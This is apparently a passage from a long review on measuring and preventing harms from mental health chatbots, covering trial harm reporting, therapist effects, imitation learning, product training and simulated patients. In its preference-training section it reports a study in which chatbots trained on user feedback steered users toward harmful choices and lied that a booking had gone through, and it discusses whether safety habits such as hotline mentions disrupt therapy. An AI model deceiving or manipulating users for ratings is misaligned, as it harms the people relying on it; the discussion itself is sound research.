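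Eisner and colleagues compared 32 sets of written procedures from trials, funders, regulators, universities and hospitals. To judge whether the treatment caused an event, an investigator typically considers whether the event began after the treatment did, and whether the patient's illness, another treatment or something else in their life could explain it. Some ask an independent committee for a second opinion. Eleven of the procedures included a rating scale, usually with five points like Linden's. *Efficacy, moderators and mediators of cognitive behavioural analysis system of psychotherapy* sets out the plan for a trial of therapy for persistent depression in which the therapists themselves make the judgement, supervised by the lead investigators and a safety board.

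Therapists have an interest in how the cause of a harm is rated. Schermuly-Haupt and colleagues compared their therapists' ratings of cause with the interviewer's and found good agreement (0.84, where 1 is perfect). But the interviewer relied only on the therapist's account, so both could easily have been wrong.

One advantage of a chatbot trial is that the investigator can read exactly what the chatbot wrote and when. But even with a perfect transcript, the investigator can only guess how the man with the angry sister would have slept without the app, and a five-point scale makes that guess look more precise than it is.

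Comparing randomised groups largely removes the need to guess whether the treatment caused each reported harm. Suppose 500 people get a chatbot and 500 go on a waiting list, and 40 people in the first group and 20 in the second report serious sleep loss. The best estimate is that the chatbot caused about 20 extra cases, or 4 in every 100 users, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1 to 7 in every 100. Allan and colleagues could not make this comparison with their 593 reports because the records did not distinguish people who got the digital treatment from people in the comparison groups.

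Comparing harms between trial groups is fair only if researchers ask both groups the same questions, in the same way and equally often. Lukka and colleagues studied 1,001 people with depression in a trial of a therapeutic computer game. The game asked for comments after each level, and 11.3% of participants reported an adverse event that way. Participants could also contact the staff, and 4.1% did so by email and 0.4% by phone. If a chatbot prompts its users for complaints while people on the waiting list get only a phone number, the chatbot will look harmful even if it isn't. For the same reason, researchers who use the Negative Effects Questionnaire should compare the groups on what happened and leave out the question about whether treatment caused it, since people on a waiting list haven't had any treatment.

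Counts of harms in a single trial are often too small to compare. Researchers can pool trials, as Hoppen, Lindemann and Morina did with 56 randomised trials of therapy for PTSD, but they can include only trials that reported harms. When one participant dies, investigators still have to examine the case individually, which involves uncertainty.

### Reporting standards, and what a chatbot trial should add

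The main standard for reporting randomised trials is a checklist called CONSORT. Duggan and colleagues summarise some of the ten recommendations in its first extension on harms, under which authors should define the harms they looked for, explain how they looked, report who stopped treatment early, and state plainly if they recorded no adverse events. An update, CONSORT Harms 2022, also calls for comprehensive reporting. But authors who follow these checklists still cannot report on a harm such as dependence if nobody asked the participants about it.

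Eisner and colleagues drew up procedures for iCharts, an international network of researchers on digital treatments for psychosis. The procedures start before the trial begins. For each event, staff decide whether it is an adverse event, whether it is serious, whether it is related to the study, and whether it is expected. An event is expected only if it is a known effect of the treatment, so hospital admission is not an expected effect of an app just because people with psychosis are often admitted.

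The network also wants teams to decide in advance how severe an event must be before they record it. One British team recorded distress only if clinical services had to intervene, so its count left out any distress that trial staff handled themselves. iCharts suggests finding events through open questions at each contact, such as "Have you had any unwanted experiences while using" the product, as well as through checklists and medical notes. It adds that a product people use alone may require extra calls or surveys.

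Taher and colleagues' panel focused on which harms should count as serious. The standard list includes birth defects, which most of the panel thought an implausible result of using a mental health app. Nearly all wanted to count suicide attempts even if the person did not go to hospital, and 16 of the 18 would include any harm that lasted more than six months. They disagreed about panic attacks. The panel's list is a reasonable starting point, but it rests on the opinions of a small group recruited from professionals rather than patients. Some panel members also co-wrote the paper, and several co-authors worked for companies that sell digital treatments.

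None of these standards was written for a chatbot that will talk at any hour for as long as the user likes. A trial of such a chatbot should also measure delayed care by asking participants in both groups when they last saw a clinician and whether they have put off an appointment or stopped taking medication. For compulsive use, the company's logs can show how long people spend on the chatbot, but researchers have to ask users whether they have tried and failed to cut down. Researchers should also measure sleep itself in both groups, because logs cannot show whether someone chatting at three in the morning is awake because of the chatbot or opened it because they could not sleep.

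Dependence on a chatbot may become obvious only when people lose access to it. Some of the teams in Eisner and colleagues' review kept recording adverse events for a set period, such as 30 days, after participants left the study. In a chatbot trial, researchers could use this period to find out how people cope without the chatbot.

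## How much do therapists differ, and what follows when one system treats everyone?

A trial can record every harm to its participants and still test only one chatbot. A therapy service employs dozens of therapists, so patients receive the same nominal treatment from different people. Studies of how much the therapist matters to patients give some idea of how far a single source of therapy can differ from the average, which becomes important when that source talks to a million people.

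### Estimating a therapist effect

The therapist effect is the share of the variation in patients' outcomes that is due to which therapist they saw. To estimate it, researchers group patients by therapist and split the variance, a standard measure of spread, into two parts. One part reflects differences between therapists' average results, and the other reflects differences between patients of the same therapist. The therapist effect, which statisticians call an intraclass correlation, is

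$$\frac{\text{variance between therapists}}{\text{variance between therapists} + \text{variance within therapists}}$$

Therapists' average patient outcomes would differ a little by chance even if all therapists were equally good. Researchers therefore use a multilevel model to estimate how much the variance between therapists exceeds what chance would produce.

In *Estimating Variability in Outcomes Attributable to Therapists*, Wampold and Brown applied this method to 6,146 patients of 581 American therapists. The patients started therapy in 2001 or 2002 and filled in a questionnaire about their distress, relationships and daily functioning. After adjusting for patients' initial distress, they found a variance of about 8.5 between therapists and 154.4 among patients of the same therapist. The therapist effect was therefore 8.5 / (8.5 + 154.4), or about 5%.

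Other estimates are mostly similar. *Transforming the effectiveness and equity of a psychological therapy service* (James, Saxon and Barkham, 2024) puts the usual figure at 5 to 7%. But *Disentangling the Therapist Effect* (Janse, Geurtzen and colleagues, 2024) found only 2 to 3% for symptoms at a Dutch clinic, and cites a review in which estimates ranged from 0.2% to 30%.

A therapist effect of 5% is larger than it sounds because it is a share of variance, which is measured in squared distances. The square root of 5% is about 0.22, so a therapist one standard deviation worse than average worsens patients' results by about 0.22 of a standard deviation. The gap between a very good therapist and a very poor one, each two standard deviations from the average, is about 0.9 of a standard deviation. By comparison, Wampold and Brown attribute at most 1 or 2% of the variance to the type of therapy.

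To check whether therapists' results were consistent, the researchers ranked therapists by how their earlier patients did and then looked at their later patients. Among 73 therapists with at least 18 patients each, 35% of the top quarter's later patients improved reliably, compared with 22% of the bottom quarter's. Therapists' degree, experience, age and gender explained almost none of the difference, so a patient could not have used them to identify the better therapists.

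The contrast can be larger between the best and worst therapists. Saxon, Firth and Barkham (2016), in *The Relationship Between Therapist Effects and Therapy Delivery Factors*, studied 61 therapists in an English service and found a therapist effect of 5.8%. The eight therapists who did significantly better than average had an average patient recovery rate of 64%, compared with 26% for the ten who did significantly worse. These figures probably exaggerate the gap somewhat, because the researchers selected the two groups by their patients' outcomes.

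Researchers have also asked what would happen if the weakest therapists stopped practising. *The Implications of Therapist Effects for Routine Practice, Policy, and Training* (Boswell, Kraus and colleagues, 2017) describes a computer simulation in which Imel and colleagues replaced the worst-performing 5% of therapists with random picks from the rest. Over ten simulated years, thousands more patients responded to treatment. James and colleagues cite an earlier calculation based on real patients, in which removing 19 weak therapists raised the recovery rate from 61.6% to 64.9%. If average therapists had treated those 19 therapists' patients, 265 more people would have recovered.

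These calculations assume that the therapists caused the poor results. Most of the studies did not randomly assign patients to therapists, so some therapists may have had harder cases in ways the questionnaires missed.

### Patients who got worse or dropped out

Most research on therapist effects concerns improvement. *The Contribution of Therapist Effects to Patient Dropout and Deterioration* (Saxon, Barkham and colleagues, 2017) instead examines patients who dropped out or got worse, using the records of 85 therapists at 14 British sites. To limit selective reporting, the study included only therapists who had recorded how treatment ended for more than 90% of their patients.

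Of 10,521 patients, 34% dropped out, but the rate for individual therapists ranged from 1.2% to 73.2%. Therapists accounted for 12.6% of the variance in dropout after adjustment for patients' age, employment, ethnicity, symptoms and risk. Twenty therapists had significantly more dropouts than average, and about half of their patients dropped out. *Therapist Effects on Dropout From a College Counseling Center Practice Research Network* (Xiao, Castonguay and colleagues, 2017) found a fairly similar therapist effect of 9.5% among 481 therapists and 10,147 clients.

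To study worsening, Saxon and colleagues used the 6,405 patients who had completed therapy and filled in a questionnaire, scored from 0 to 40, before and after. A change of five points is more than measurement error would explain. Only 67 patients (1.0%) got worse by that much, and 44 of the 85 therapists had no such patient, which left too little data for the model. The researchers therefore counted anyone who got worse by more than one point, which raised the number to 287 patients (4.5%), but many of them may not really have changed.

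By this looser definition, the share of a therapist's patients who got worse ranged from 0% to 15.4%, and therapists accounted for 10.1% of the variance (95% interval 4.9% to 17.8%). Four therapists did significantly worse than average, with rates between 11.8% and 14.9%. By the stricter five-point definition, three of those four had rates of about 3% and the fourth had 1.5%, compared with 1.1% for average therapists.

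Therapists' dropout rates had almost no relation to how often their remaining patients got worse. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.07, indistinguishable from zero. Janse and colleagues also found only weak correlations between therapists' results on different outcomes. One explanation is that keeping patients and not harming them are separate skills. Another is that patients who were getting worse left before anyone could measure it, since Saxon and colleagues had no final scores for people who dropped out. Either way, keeping users coming back does not show that a chatbot does them no harm.

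### How much of the range is luck?

The 15.4% figure is less alarming than it looks. Caseloads in the analysis of worsening ran from 13 to 180 patients, with an average of about 75. Suppose that all 85 therapists were equally safe and that every patient had a 4.5% chance of getting worse. Chance alone would usually (about 95% of the time or more) produce results within these ranges:

| Patients seen | Patients who get worse | Rate |
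|---|---|---|
| 13 | 0 to 2 | 0% to 15.4% |
| 75 | 0 to 7 | 0% to 9.3% |
| 180 | 3 to 14 | 1.7% to 7.8% |

The highest rate in the study equals two patients out of 13, and the therapist who had it was not among the four the model identified. This suggests a small caseload and bad luck. About one in nine average therapists with 13 patients would have a rate at least that high. The Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy has published an analysis showing the same pattern. Differences between therapists looked larger when each had few clients in the database, and they shrank in a multilevel model.

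The 10.1% share, however, is an estimate of how much therapists differ after the model has allowed for chance, and it can be converted into rates. For a yes-or-no outcome, researchers usually work with log odds and set the variance within therapists at 3.29. A therapist effect of 10.1% then implies a variance between therapists of about 0.37. If the typical therapist's underlying rate is about 4%, a therapist who is one standard deviation worse has a rate of about 7%, and 95% of therapists have rates between roughly 1% and 12%. These figures are rough because the 10.1% estimate is rough, but a difference of three percentage points between two therapists would be quite ordinary.

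### One system for a million people

Suppose that a million people go to therapists and that, on average, 5% get worse. Individual therapists' rates typically differ from this average by about three percentage points in either direction. If 20,000 therapists see 50 patients each, these differences almost entirely cancel out, and the number of patients who get worse will very probably be within about 600 of 50,000.

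If one chatbot treats all million people, its rate of bad outcomes isn't averaged with anyone else's. If that rate is 8%, three points above the therapists' average, the chatbot makes 80,000 people worse, 30,000 more than the therapists would. A rate three points below average would mean 30,000 fewer. Copying one randomly chosen therapist to treat everyone would leave the expected number of bad outcomes unchanged but make a very bad total far more likely. Roughly one pick in six would be at least three points worse than average.

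This comparison favors chatbots by assuming that their rates would be spread around the same average as therapists' rates, which nobody knows to be true. It also favors therapists by assuming that their mistakes are independent, when therapists read the same books and follow the same fashions, such as debriefing. But there were always some who refused or improvised, and their patients were spared if the fashion was harmful.

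The closest evidence about a standardised treatment comes from online courses. In *A secondary analysis investigating therapist-effects in a guided internet-based intervention* (2026), Heinrich, Zagorscak and colleagues reanalysed three trials in which about 4,600 adults with symptoms of depression worked through the same course while therapists sent them written feedback. Differences between therapists accounted for only 0.2 to 0.7% of the variance in symptom change. When a fixed programme supplies most of the treatment, patients' results seem to depend much less on the therapist and more on the quality of the programme. But a study in which everyone gets the same programme cannot measure how much programmes differ.

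The formula for the therapist effect requires the variance between chatbots, which researchers cannot estimate from a trial of one chatbot, just as they cannot learn how much therapists differ by studying one therapist. Recruiting 10,000 participants instead of 500 would make the estimate of that chatbot's rate of harm more precise, but would add no information about its competitors. Wampold and Brown similarly note that if the analysis of a therapy trial treats the therapists as fixed, its conclusions apply only to those therapists.

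The next version of the same chatbot is a harder case. It probably resembles the last one, but a trial of one version cannot show how closely. Even comparing three or four chatbots would give only a rough estimate of how much they differ, since Saxon and colleagues had 85 therapists and still could not say whether the therapist effect on worsening was nearer 5% or 18%.

A chatbot's failures are also correlated across its users. Suppose a model tends to encourage people who say they feel well enough to stop their medication. If one in 1,000 of its million users says this, about 1,000 people are likely to get the same bad advice. If they had each asked a different therapist, some would have got bad advice too, but most therapists would have told them to talk to whoever prescribed the drug. A user who seeks a second opinion from another app may get much the same answer because it runs on the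 same model, and that answer will look like independent confirmation.

### Where a single system has the advantage

A chatbot does not give all its users the same treatment, so a developer could object that it is not really one therapist. Its replies vary with what the user writes, the company's hidden instructions and the randomness in how the model picks words. The random variation largely averages out, but the variation that depends on the user does not, because it concentrates harm in particular groups. Suppose one user in 20 is vulnerable. If 24% of these users got worse and 4% of the others did, the overall rate would be 5%, the same as the therapists' average in the example. Researchers would have to recruit enough vulnerable people to a trial to detect the difference, and the trials that Heinrich and colleagues analysed excluded people with raised suicidality.

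Developers have a better argument when they point to their complete transcripts, which are an advantage because therapists' own impressions can be badly wrong. Wampold and Brown cite a study in which 48 therapists failed to recognise when their patients were getting worse.

Having many users also makes a chatbot's outcomes easier to measure. No statistical method can reliably identify a bad therapist from 13 patients. If 10,000 chatbot users completed a questionnaire before and after using it, a rate of 8% would have a margin of error of only about half a percentage point. The company would still need a comparison group and follow-up answers from people who had stopped using the chatbot.

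A software company could also replace a faulty model in an afternoon, correcting the fault everywhere at once, which no profession can do. *Do psychotherapists improve with time and experience* (2016) found that therapists' results got very slightly worse on average as they gained experience. Deliberate efforts to improve can work better, but they are slow. James and colleagues describe an English service that managers and clinicians spent three years improving. In the second half of that period, practitioners received individual feedback on their results, and the therapist effect among the 35 who stayed throughout fell by more than 60%.

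The speed is an advantage only if the company knows about the fault and the correction is sound. An update meant to stop a chatbot from agreeing with delusions might make it brusque with grieving people, and everyone would get the new behaviour on the same day. Releasing an update to a random tenth of users first would limit the damage and create a comparison group.

A service that carefully assesses a new therapist protects perhaps 50 patients a year. The same effort spent testing a chatbot could protect a million, so it makes sense to demand much more evidence about the chatbot than anyone demands about an individual therapist.

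### Which humans should a chatbot have to match?

The average therapist is the obvious benchmark, particularly for a chatbot that people use instead of therapy. A bad therapist with a normal caseload harms a handful of patients, so tolerating one is a much smaller decision than allowing an equally harmful chatbot to treat a million people. A company might still argue that, because society tolerates therapists who are much worse than average, its product should only have to match the worst one still in practice. In the figures from Saxon and colleagues, that standard would allow a chatbot that made 12% of its users worse, compared with 4.6% for average therapists, a difference of 74,000 people per million users.

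No one has decided that the worst therapists are acceptable, either. Therapists generally get and keep their licences without showing how their patients fare. Wampold and Brown note that therapists in independent practice rarely collect outcome data, and they list monitoring by licensing boards only as a controversial option. Boswell and colleagues add that therapists tend to overrate their own effectiveness, so their impressions can't substitute for outcome data. Education Next's *The Therapist Widget Effect* later quoted Wampold's complaint that there is "no other profession where your performance is so ignored". A licence reflects training and supervised practice, and a board can revoke it for misconduct, but it is not evidence that the holder's patients do better than they would have without treatment.

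For people who cannot get a therapist, the relevant comparison is with no therapy, and a chatbot that is worse than a therapist may still be better than nothing. Suppose that 8% of a chatbot's users get worse, and that 5% would have done so with a therapist and 12% with neither. If 700,000 of a million users had no other source of help, the chatbot prevents 28,000 of them from getting worse. If the other 300,000 used it in place of a therapist they could have seen, an extra 9,000 of them get worse. The chatbot does more good than harm overall, although a therapist would have been the better choice for 30% of its users.

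The fair benchmark therefore depends on what users would otherwise have done, and how strict it should be is partly a policy question. A chatbot that does worse than no treatment fails any reasonable standard. To claim that its product is as safe as a therapist, a company would need outcome data from therapists who treat similar patients. England's state-funded talking therapy services could supply some, because they measure patients' symptoms at every session. In most other places, researchers would have to include a group of therapists and their patients in the chatbot's trial.

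## What does training on therapists' words teach a system, and what does it miss?

A company that wants its chatbot to do as well as good therapists could train it on what therapists say. Take a collection of transcripts. Let $a_{i,t}$ be the therapist's $t$-th utterance in conversation $i$, and let $h_{i,t}$ be everything that either person said before it. Imitation training adjusts the model's numbers, $\theta$, to make this sum as large as possible:

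$$\sum_i \sum_t \log p_\theta(a_{i,t} \mid h_{i,t})$$

Each term in the training objective is the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the therapist's actual words, given the conversation so far. The patient's outcome does not appear in any term, so swapping the medical records of a patient who recovered and one who was hospitalized would not change the trained model.

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) describes imitation learning as trying to match an expert on a measure of success that the learner never sees. Its theory does not require the expert to perform well. A perfect copy of a therapist would at best get that therapist's results, and there are several reasons to expect less.

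### What the therapist knew

Therapists act on information that the transcript leaves out. Suppose a patient says "I'm fine", and her therapist asks whether she has been thinking about suicide. He asks because her voice is flat and because, according to his notes, she said the same thing a week before an overdose. A model trained on the transcript gets only the two lines of text. If therapists respond to "I'm fine" with this question one time in 20, the model will learn to ask it about that often, but it can't tell which patients need it.

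Sometimes a model uses a substitute for the missing information. Worried therapists tend to ask several safety questions in a row, so the best clue that a therapist will ask one is that they have just asked another. A model can predict most safety questions this way without learning what prompts the first. Engineers call this causal confusion, because the model relies on something that accompanies the expert's decision instead of what caused it. The model would do well on transcripts, where a therapist has already asked the first question, but with a real user it might never ask one.

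### Whose words, and which moments

Training also gives a bad therapist's words the same weight as a good one's. If a third of the therapists in the data tell people who fear lifts to take the stairs, the model will learn to say so about a third of the time. The data may even favour treatment that isn't working. A patient who recovers after six sessions leaves six transcripts, while one who hasn't recovered after 60 leaves 60. Unless the developers correct for this, the second treatment counts ten times as much as the first.

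Dangerous moments, however, are rare in therapy. In *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful*, Suhas, Sherrill and colleagues (2026) sampled 250 moments from synthetic trauma therapy conversations, and a language model classed only six as involving imminent risk. The exact share means little because the conversations were synthetic, but Suhas and colleagues are surely right that most of what people say in therapy does not concern an immediate danger to life.

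If one therapist reply in 1,000 responds to such a danger, a model could handle the other 999 perfectly, get that one badly wrong, and still have an excellent average score.

### When small errors add up

During training, the model always continues a conversation that a therapist has conducted up to that point, but in use it continues conversations it has conducted itself. Suppose a chatbot mistakes a user's joke about his late uncle for grief. The user politely goes along with it, and ten replies later they are still discussing a death that hardly affected him. A competent therapist would not have let the conversation go this way, so the training transcripts contain no example of how to correct it.

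Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Suppose that a model makes an error in a fraction $\varepsilon$ of its replies when it continues therapists' conversations. If an error had no effect on later replies, a conversation with $T$ replies would contain $T\varepsilon$ errors on average. When the model has to continue its own conversations, the average can be as high as $T^2\varepsilon$, although it can never exceed $T$. For 40 replies and an error rate of 1%, the two figures are

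$$T\varepsilon = 40 \times 0.01 = 0.4 \qquad\qquad T^2\varepsilon = 40^2 \times 0.01 = 16$$

An average of 16 errors is possible if all the errors behind the 1% rate fall in the opening reply. Because the 1% is averaged over 40 replies, the opening is then wrong 40% of the time. If a bad opening makes every later reply wrong too, 40% of conversations contain 40 errors each, an average of 16 per conversation. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) explains the bound with a slightly milder case, in which the model is equally likely to slip at any point and gets every later reply wrong. The average is then about seven errors. Doubling the conversation to 80 replies would double the lower figure to 0.8 but quadruple the bound to 64.

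The bound is a worst case, not a forecast, because it covers every task that anyone could construct, including ones where a single mistake means failure. Mistakes in therapy are usually easier to recover from, since a user can say "No, that's not what I meant" and correct the misunderstanding.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) proposed a remedy in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. They let the model act, asked an expert what to do in the situations the model reached, and added the answers to the training data. If the expert can recover from a mistake within a few steps, errors then grow only in proportion to the length of the task. To use this method on a chatbot, clinicians would have to read its conversations and write what they would have said at each point.

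Foster and colleagues showed that the number of errors need not grow with the square of a task's length, even without such corrections. They analysed the logarithmic objective that language models use and proved that, for an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation, the damage grows at most in proportion to length. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the imitator did no worse relative to the expert on longer tasks.

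Therapists are less predictable than that, and for unpredictable experts the worst case is still quadratic unless mistakes are recoverable. The main results also assume that the model can reproduce the expert's behaviour exactly, which it can't do if the therapist is responding to a tone of voice that the model never hears.

There is some evidence that chatbots get worse over long conversations. Cheng, Kang and Jiang (2026), in *The Slow Drift of Support*, tested three leading language models in long mental health dialogues and found that their safety boundaries gradually weakened as the models offered the user comfort. Tests of single replies would miss this. The study doesn't directly test Ross and Bagnell's theory, however, because the testers deliberately applied pressure and the models' training went well beyond imitation.

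Developers may be able to correct some of this drift easily. In an example from *Drift No More?* (2025), a small model that had begun to exceed a word limit stayed within it again as soon as someone repeated the instructions. Clinical judgement is probably harder to restore than adherence to a word limit.

### How developers trained Therabot, Ash and Tee

Therabot's developers ran into some of these problems early on, as Nicholas Jacobson explained in two podcast interviews, Depresh Mode's *Generative AI Chatbot Delivers Great Results for Mental Health* and What's Your Problem?'s *Can a Chatbot Treat Depression?* (2025). The team started in 2019 with hundreds of thousands of conversations from online peer-support forums. When they told the resulting model that they felt depressed and asked what to do, it replied, in Jacobson's paraphrase, that it struggled to get out of bed and wanted its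 life to be over. The reply resembled what someone might post on a forum for people with depression.

Next they trained a model on thousands of videos made for training psychotherapists, some with real patients and some with actors. Asked the same question, the new model answered "mm hmm". In a consulting room, that murmur comes with a nod and an attentive look, which the text left out. Within about five turns, the model would often trace the user's problems to their mother or their parents, even if nobody had mentioned them. The team judged only about one in ten replies acceptable. Jacobson said the model had learned the patterns in its data well, but they were the wrong data for a text chat.

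The team then wrote its own data. Over about five and a half years, about 100 people spent more than 100,000 hours on the project. They went chapter by chapter through manuals for treatments that had succeeded in randomised trials and wrote dialogues, scripting both the patient's lines and the ideal therapist's. A second person reviewed every dialogue before it went into the training set. By mid-2022, the team rated about nine in ten replies as what it wanted.

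At that rate, a conversation with 40 replies would still contain about four that fell short. The team spent the next two years trying to provoke dangerous replies, such as ones encouraging someone who might have an eating disorder to lose weight, and added new dialogues wherever it found a fault. This resembles the remedy that Ross and colleagues proposed.

Written dialogues avoid several problems with transcripts. Writers can have the ideal therapist respond only to what is on the page and can include as many emergencies as they like, and reviewers can remove bad advice. But the patients are invented, so the replies were never tested on real ones. The manuals provide indirect evidence that the replies would help, since the treatments had worked when human therapists delivered them.

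Real users also raise subjects that the writers didn't think of. In Therabot's trial, staff had to correct medical advice from the chatbot, including advice on treating sexually transmitted diseases. Jacobson considered that advice fairly reasonable, but the team had not expected the chatbot to give any.

Slingshot AI, a New York start-up, trained its chatbot Ash in more stages. The fullest public account is *Training Ash, Slingshot AI's foundation LLM for psychology*, a promotional page from Nebius, which supplied the computing power. The model first learned from a large collection of behavioural health data covering many schools of therapy, although Nebius does not say where the data came from. Clinicians then fine-tuned it. Slingshot AI says this included teaching it when to challenge someone, stay silent or end a conversation.

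In the last stage, software scores Ash's replies, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The most heavily weighted part of the score comes from a model trained on thousands of comparisons by clinical experts. Other parts come from another language model's evaluations, users' ratings and whether users return to the app.

Nebius presents the expert comparisons as a way to keep Ash in line with long-term clinical outcomes. But an expert who chooses between two replies is predicting an outcome rather than measuring it. Rewarding return visits is riskier, because people may come back to a chatbot that helps them or to one that has replaced their friends. In slides published by the FDA, Slingshot AI stated that Ash discourages heavy use, and gave an example in which Ash suggests sleep to someone who wants to keep chatting at three in the morning. Any reward for bringing people back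 would conflict with that design rule.

Talkspace, which sells therapy by video and text message, launched Tee in June 2026. Talkspace (2026) describes Tee as a fine-tuned language model, supported by software that screens for ten kinds of risk and by clinicians who can step in. Chief executive Jon Cohen told TD Cowen (2026) that the company was training Tee on its own mental health database, "on top of other LLMs".

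Descriptions of that database vary. Fierce Healthcare's *Talkspace sees big opportunities to lead AI in mental health* quotes the company as claiming hundreds of millions of anonymised therapy transcripts. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce cites about 450 million pieces of data, including diagnoses, treatment goals and appointment notes. One company seems unlikely to have recorded hundreds of millions of whole sessions, so the first figure probably counts individual messages.

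Talkspace's data may suit a chatbot better than videos do, because much of its therapy takes place in writing. Diagnoses and notes could also give the model some of the information the therapist had. But a new user of Tee may have no notes, and a model that had learned to rely on them would have to guess at that information.

### Training on what people prefer

Ash's final training stage is partly a form of preference training, which developers of general-purpose chatbots also use. People compare pairs of replies, a second model learns to predict which reply they will choose, and the developers train the chatbot to produce replies that the second model scores highly. This can correct some faults of imitation, because raters can mark down advice that a bad therapist might give, and they judge the chatbot's own replies, including those in conversations that no therapist would have got into.

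People rate a reply before anyone knows what it will lead to. The man who was dreading his sister's wedding would probably have given the highest rating to the reply that helped him stay at home. Raters and users also tend to like replies that agree with them, so preference training can teach a model to agree.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) tested the effect of going further and training directly on users' feedback in four kinds of conversation, including therapy-like talk about a personal problem. In another kind, a user was deciding whether to do something such as try smoking, and later gave feedback that depended on what they had done. Training led the chatbot to give advice that made harmful choices more likely when those choices raised the later ratings. A chatbot that helped with bookings and asked users to rate its help learned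 to lie that a booking had gone through. The settings were artificial and built to bring out the problem, so the results show that it can happen but not how often it does in products.

### Safety habits that interrupt treatment

Preference training also teaches models to be cautious, for instance by reassuring people in distress and giving them a hotline number. Suhas and colleagues argue that these habits can interfere with treatment. Their main test used prolonged exposure, a therapy for PTSD in which patients relive a traumatic memory aloud until it distresses them less. During this part, the therapist mostly keeps the patient focused on the memory. Calming the patient too early can reinforce the avoidance that keeps the disorder going.

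The researchers gave four language models the 250 moments from therapy. Three other models scored each reply from 0 to 1 on several criteria, including whether it acknowledged the client's distress, suited the therapy and followed the protocol. In one example, a client recalling a car crash describes blaring horns and uncontrollable shaking. The protocol calls for a short request to rate her distress. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite instead produced a reply telling her to notice her feet on the floor, assuring her that she was safe and mentioning a crisis line. A rater who didn't know the therapy might well have preferred Gemini's reply to the short request.

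All four models acknowledged distress well, with average scores between about 0.91 and 1. But in the six imminent-risk cases, three models scored only 0.22 to 0.33 for how well their replies suited the therapy, and two scored zero for following the protocol. The most common fault was pulling patients back to the present too early. Judges flagged replies 274 times for mentioning hotlines or emergency services during an exercise, and only two of those flags were for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

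A second test used 146 exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), in which the model had to challenge an unhelpful thought and suggest a more balanced one. All four models did well, scoring 0.93 to 0.96 overall. The researchers then made 29 harder versions by adding distressed language, such as a mention of thoughts of self-harm, to ordinary exercises.

| Model | Overall, original exercises | Overall, harder versions | What changed |
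|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.96 | 0.84 | Added safety check-ins |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 0.96 | 0.95 | Very little |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.96 | 0.95 | Very little |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.93 | 0.74 | Left exercises unfinished |

Sonnet's score for avoiding unnecessary safety messages fell from 0.99 to 0.61. This penalty is questionable, because many clinicians would want a therapist to ask about a client's thoughts of hurting herself if she mentions them, and Sonnet generally completed the exercise before asking.

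The evidence about trauma therapy is stronger, but it also has serious weaknesses. No clinician rated the replies, and the three judges agreed only slightly more than chance on whether a reply suited the therapy (0.27, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). At least one of the six imminent-risk cases was a client remembering a hostage situation, so the model that sorted the cases may itself have misclassified a memory as a present danger. The paper also reports two different averages for Sonnet's replies in those six cases, 0.72 and 0.33.

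Suhas and colleagues also did not compare any model with a version without safety training, so they could not establish that this training caused the faults. Qwen and Gemini did badly in the exposure test but hardly changed in the harder CBT test, which a single cause would not easily explain. The study gives good reason to test general safety habits within the treatment a chatbot is supposed to deliver, but not to remove them from a general-purpose chatbot, which cannot know whether someone describing an attack is doing an exercise or needs the police.

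### Could averaging or outcomes solve the problem?

A model trained on thousands of therapists can avoid the faults of any one of them, but it can also entrench errors that many of them share, such as the belief in debriefing. Suppose 70 of 100 therapists would answer a message in the same sensible way, and the other 30 would each make a different mistake. A model that always picks the most likely reply would be right every time, and so better than the average therapist. But if 60 of the 100 would make the same mistake, the model would make it every time. Chatbots usually pick their words with some randomness, which brings back some of the individual therapists' quirks.

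Another answer is to supplement imitation by rewarding the model for results. *TherapyGym* (2026) rewarded small models for their scores on the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale, which measures a therapist's skill at cognitive therapy. Clinicians who did not know which version they were rating gave average skill scores of 0.15 to the models before this training and 0.57 after it. This is good evidence that rewards can improve technique, but it does not show whether patients would benefit.

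*When Clients Stop Following* (2026) gets closer to outcomes by rewarding a counselling model when a simulated client's emotional state improves. It also rewards progress through the stages of counselling, which is sensible because a model rewarded only for immediate relief would learn to help people avoid what they fear. Both rewards are still proxies for how a real patient fares over the following months. Such rewards can also be hard to use. *The Thinking Therapist* (2025), which describes a model for another form of therapy, reports that its developers considered rewards from language-model judges but gave up after repeated training failures, partly because they could not create a smooth reward signal.

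Training on real patients' outcomes would be harder. If a patient has eight sessions with 40 replies in each, all 320 replies have to be judged by a single change in her depression score, and she might have improved anyway. Imitating only the transcripts of patients who recovered would be simpler, but it would favour therapists with easy cases and discard many of the conversations with people in serious danger, which were already too rare in the data.

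## What can simulated patients reveal before real people are exposed?

Developers can test how a chatbot responds to people in serious danger by having a language model play the patient, so nobody gets hurt if the chatbot handles a crisis badly.

A tester first writes a patient's profile, with an age, symptoms, a history and a reason for seeking help. A language model follows this profile to write the patient's messages, adapting them to the chatbot's replies. The wording changes from run to run, so the tester usually repeats each pairing of patient and chatbot several times. Clinicians or another language model then judge the transcripts against written criteria, such as whether the chatbot asked about suicide after the patient hinted at it.

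Three studies used this method in different ways. *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* (Steenstra, Pedrelli and colleagues, 2026) simulated four weeks of therapy for alcohol use disorder. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) introduced SIM-VAIL, a test that pairs psychiatric vulnerabilities with things a user might want from a chatbot. *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) simulated teenagers aged 13 to 17.

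| | Steenstra and colleagues | Weilnhammer and colleagues | Mock and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated people | 15 profiles | 30 profiles (5 vulnerabilities × 6 intents) | 106 scenarios in 983 versions |
| Model playing them | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
| Size | 369 sessions | 810 conversations | 32,555 conversations |
| Maximum length | 4 sessions of 48 exchanges | 10 exchanges | 20 exchanges |
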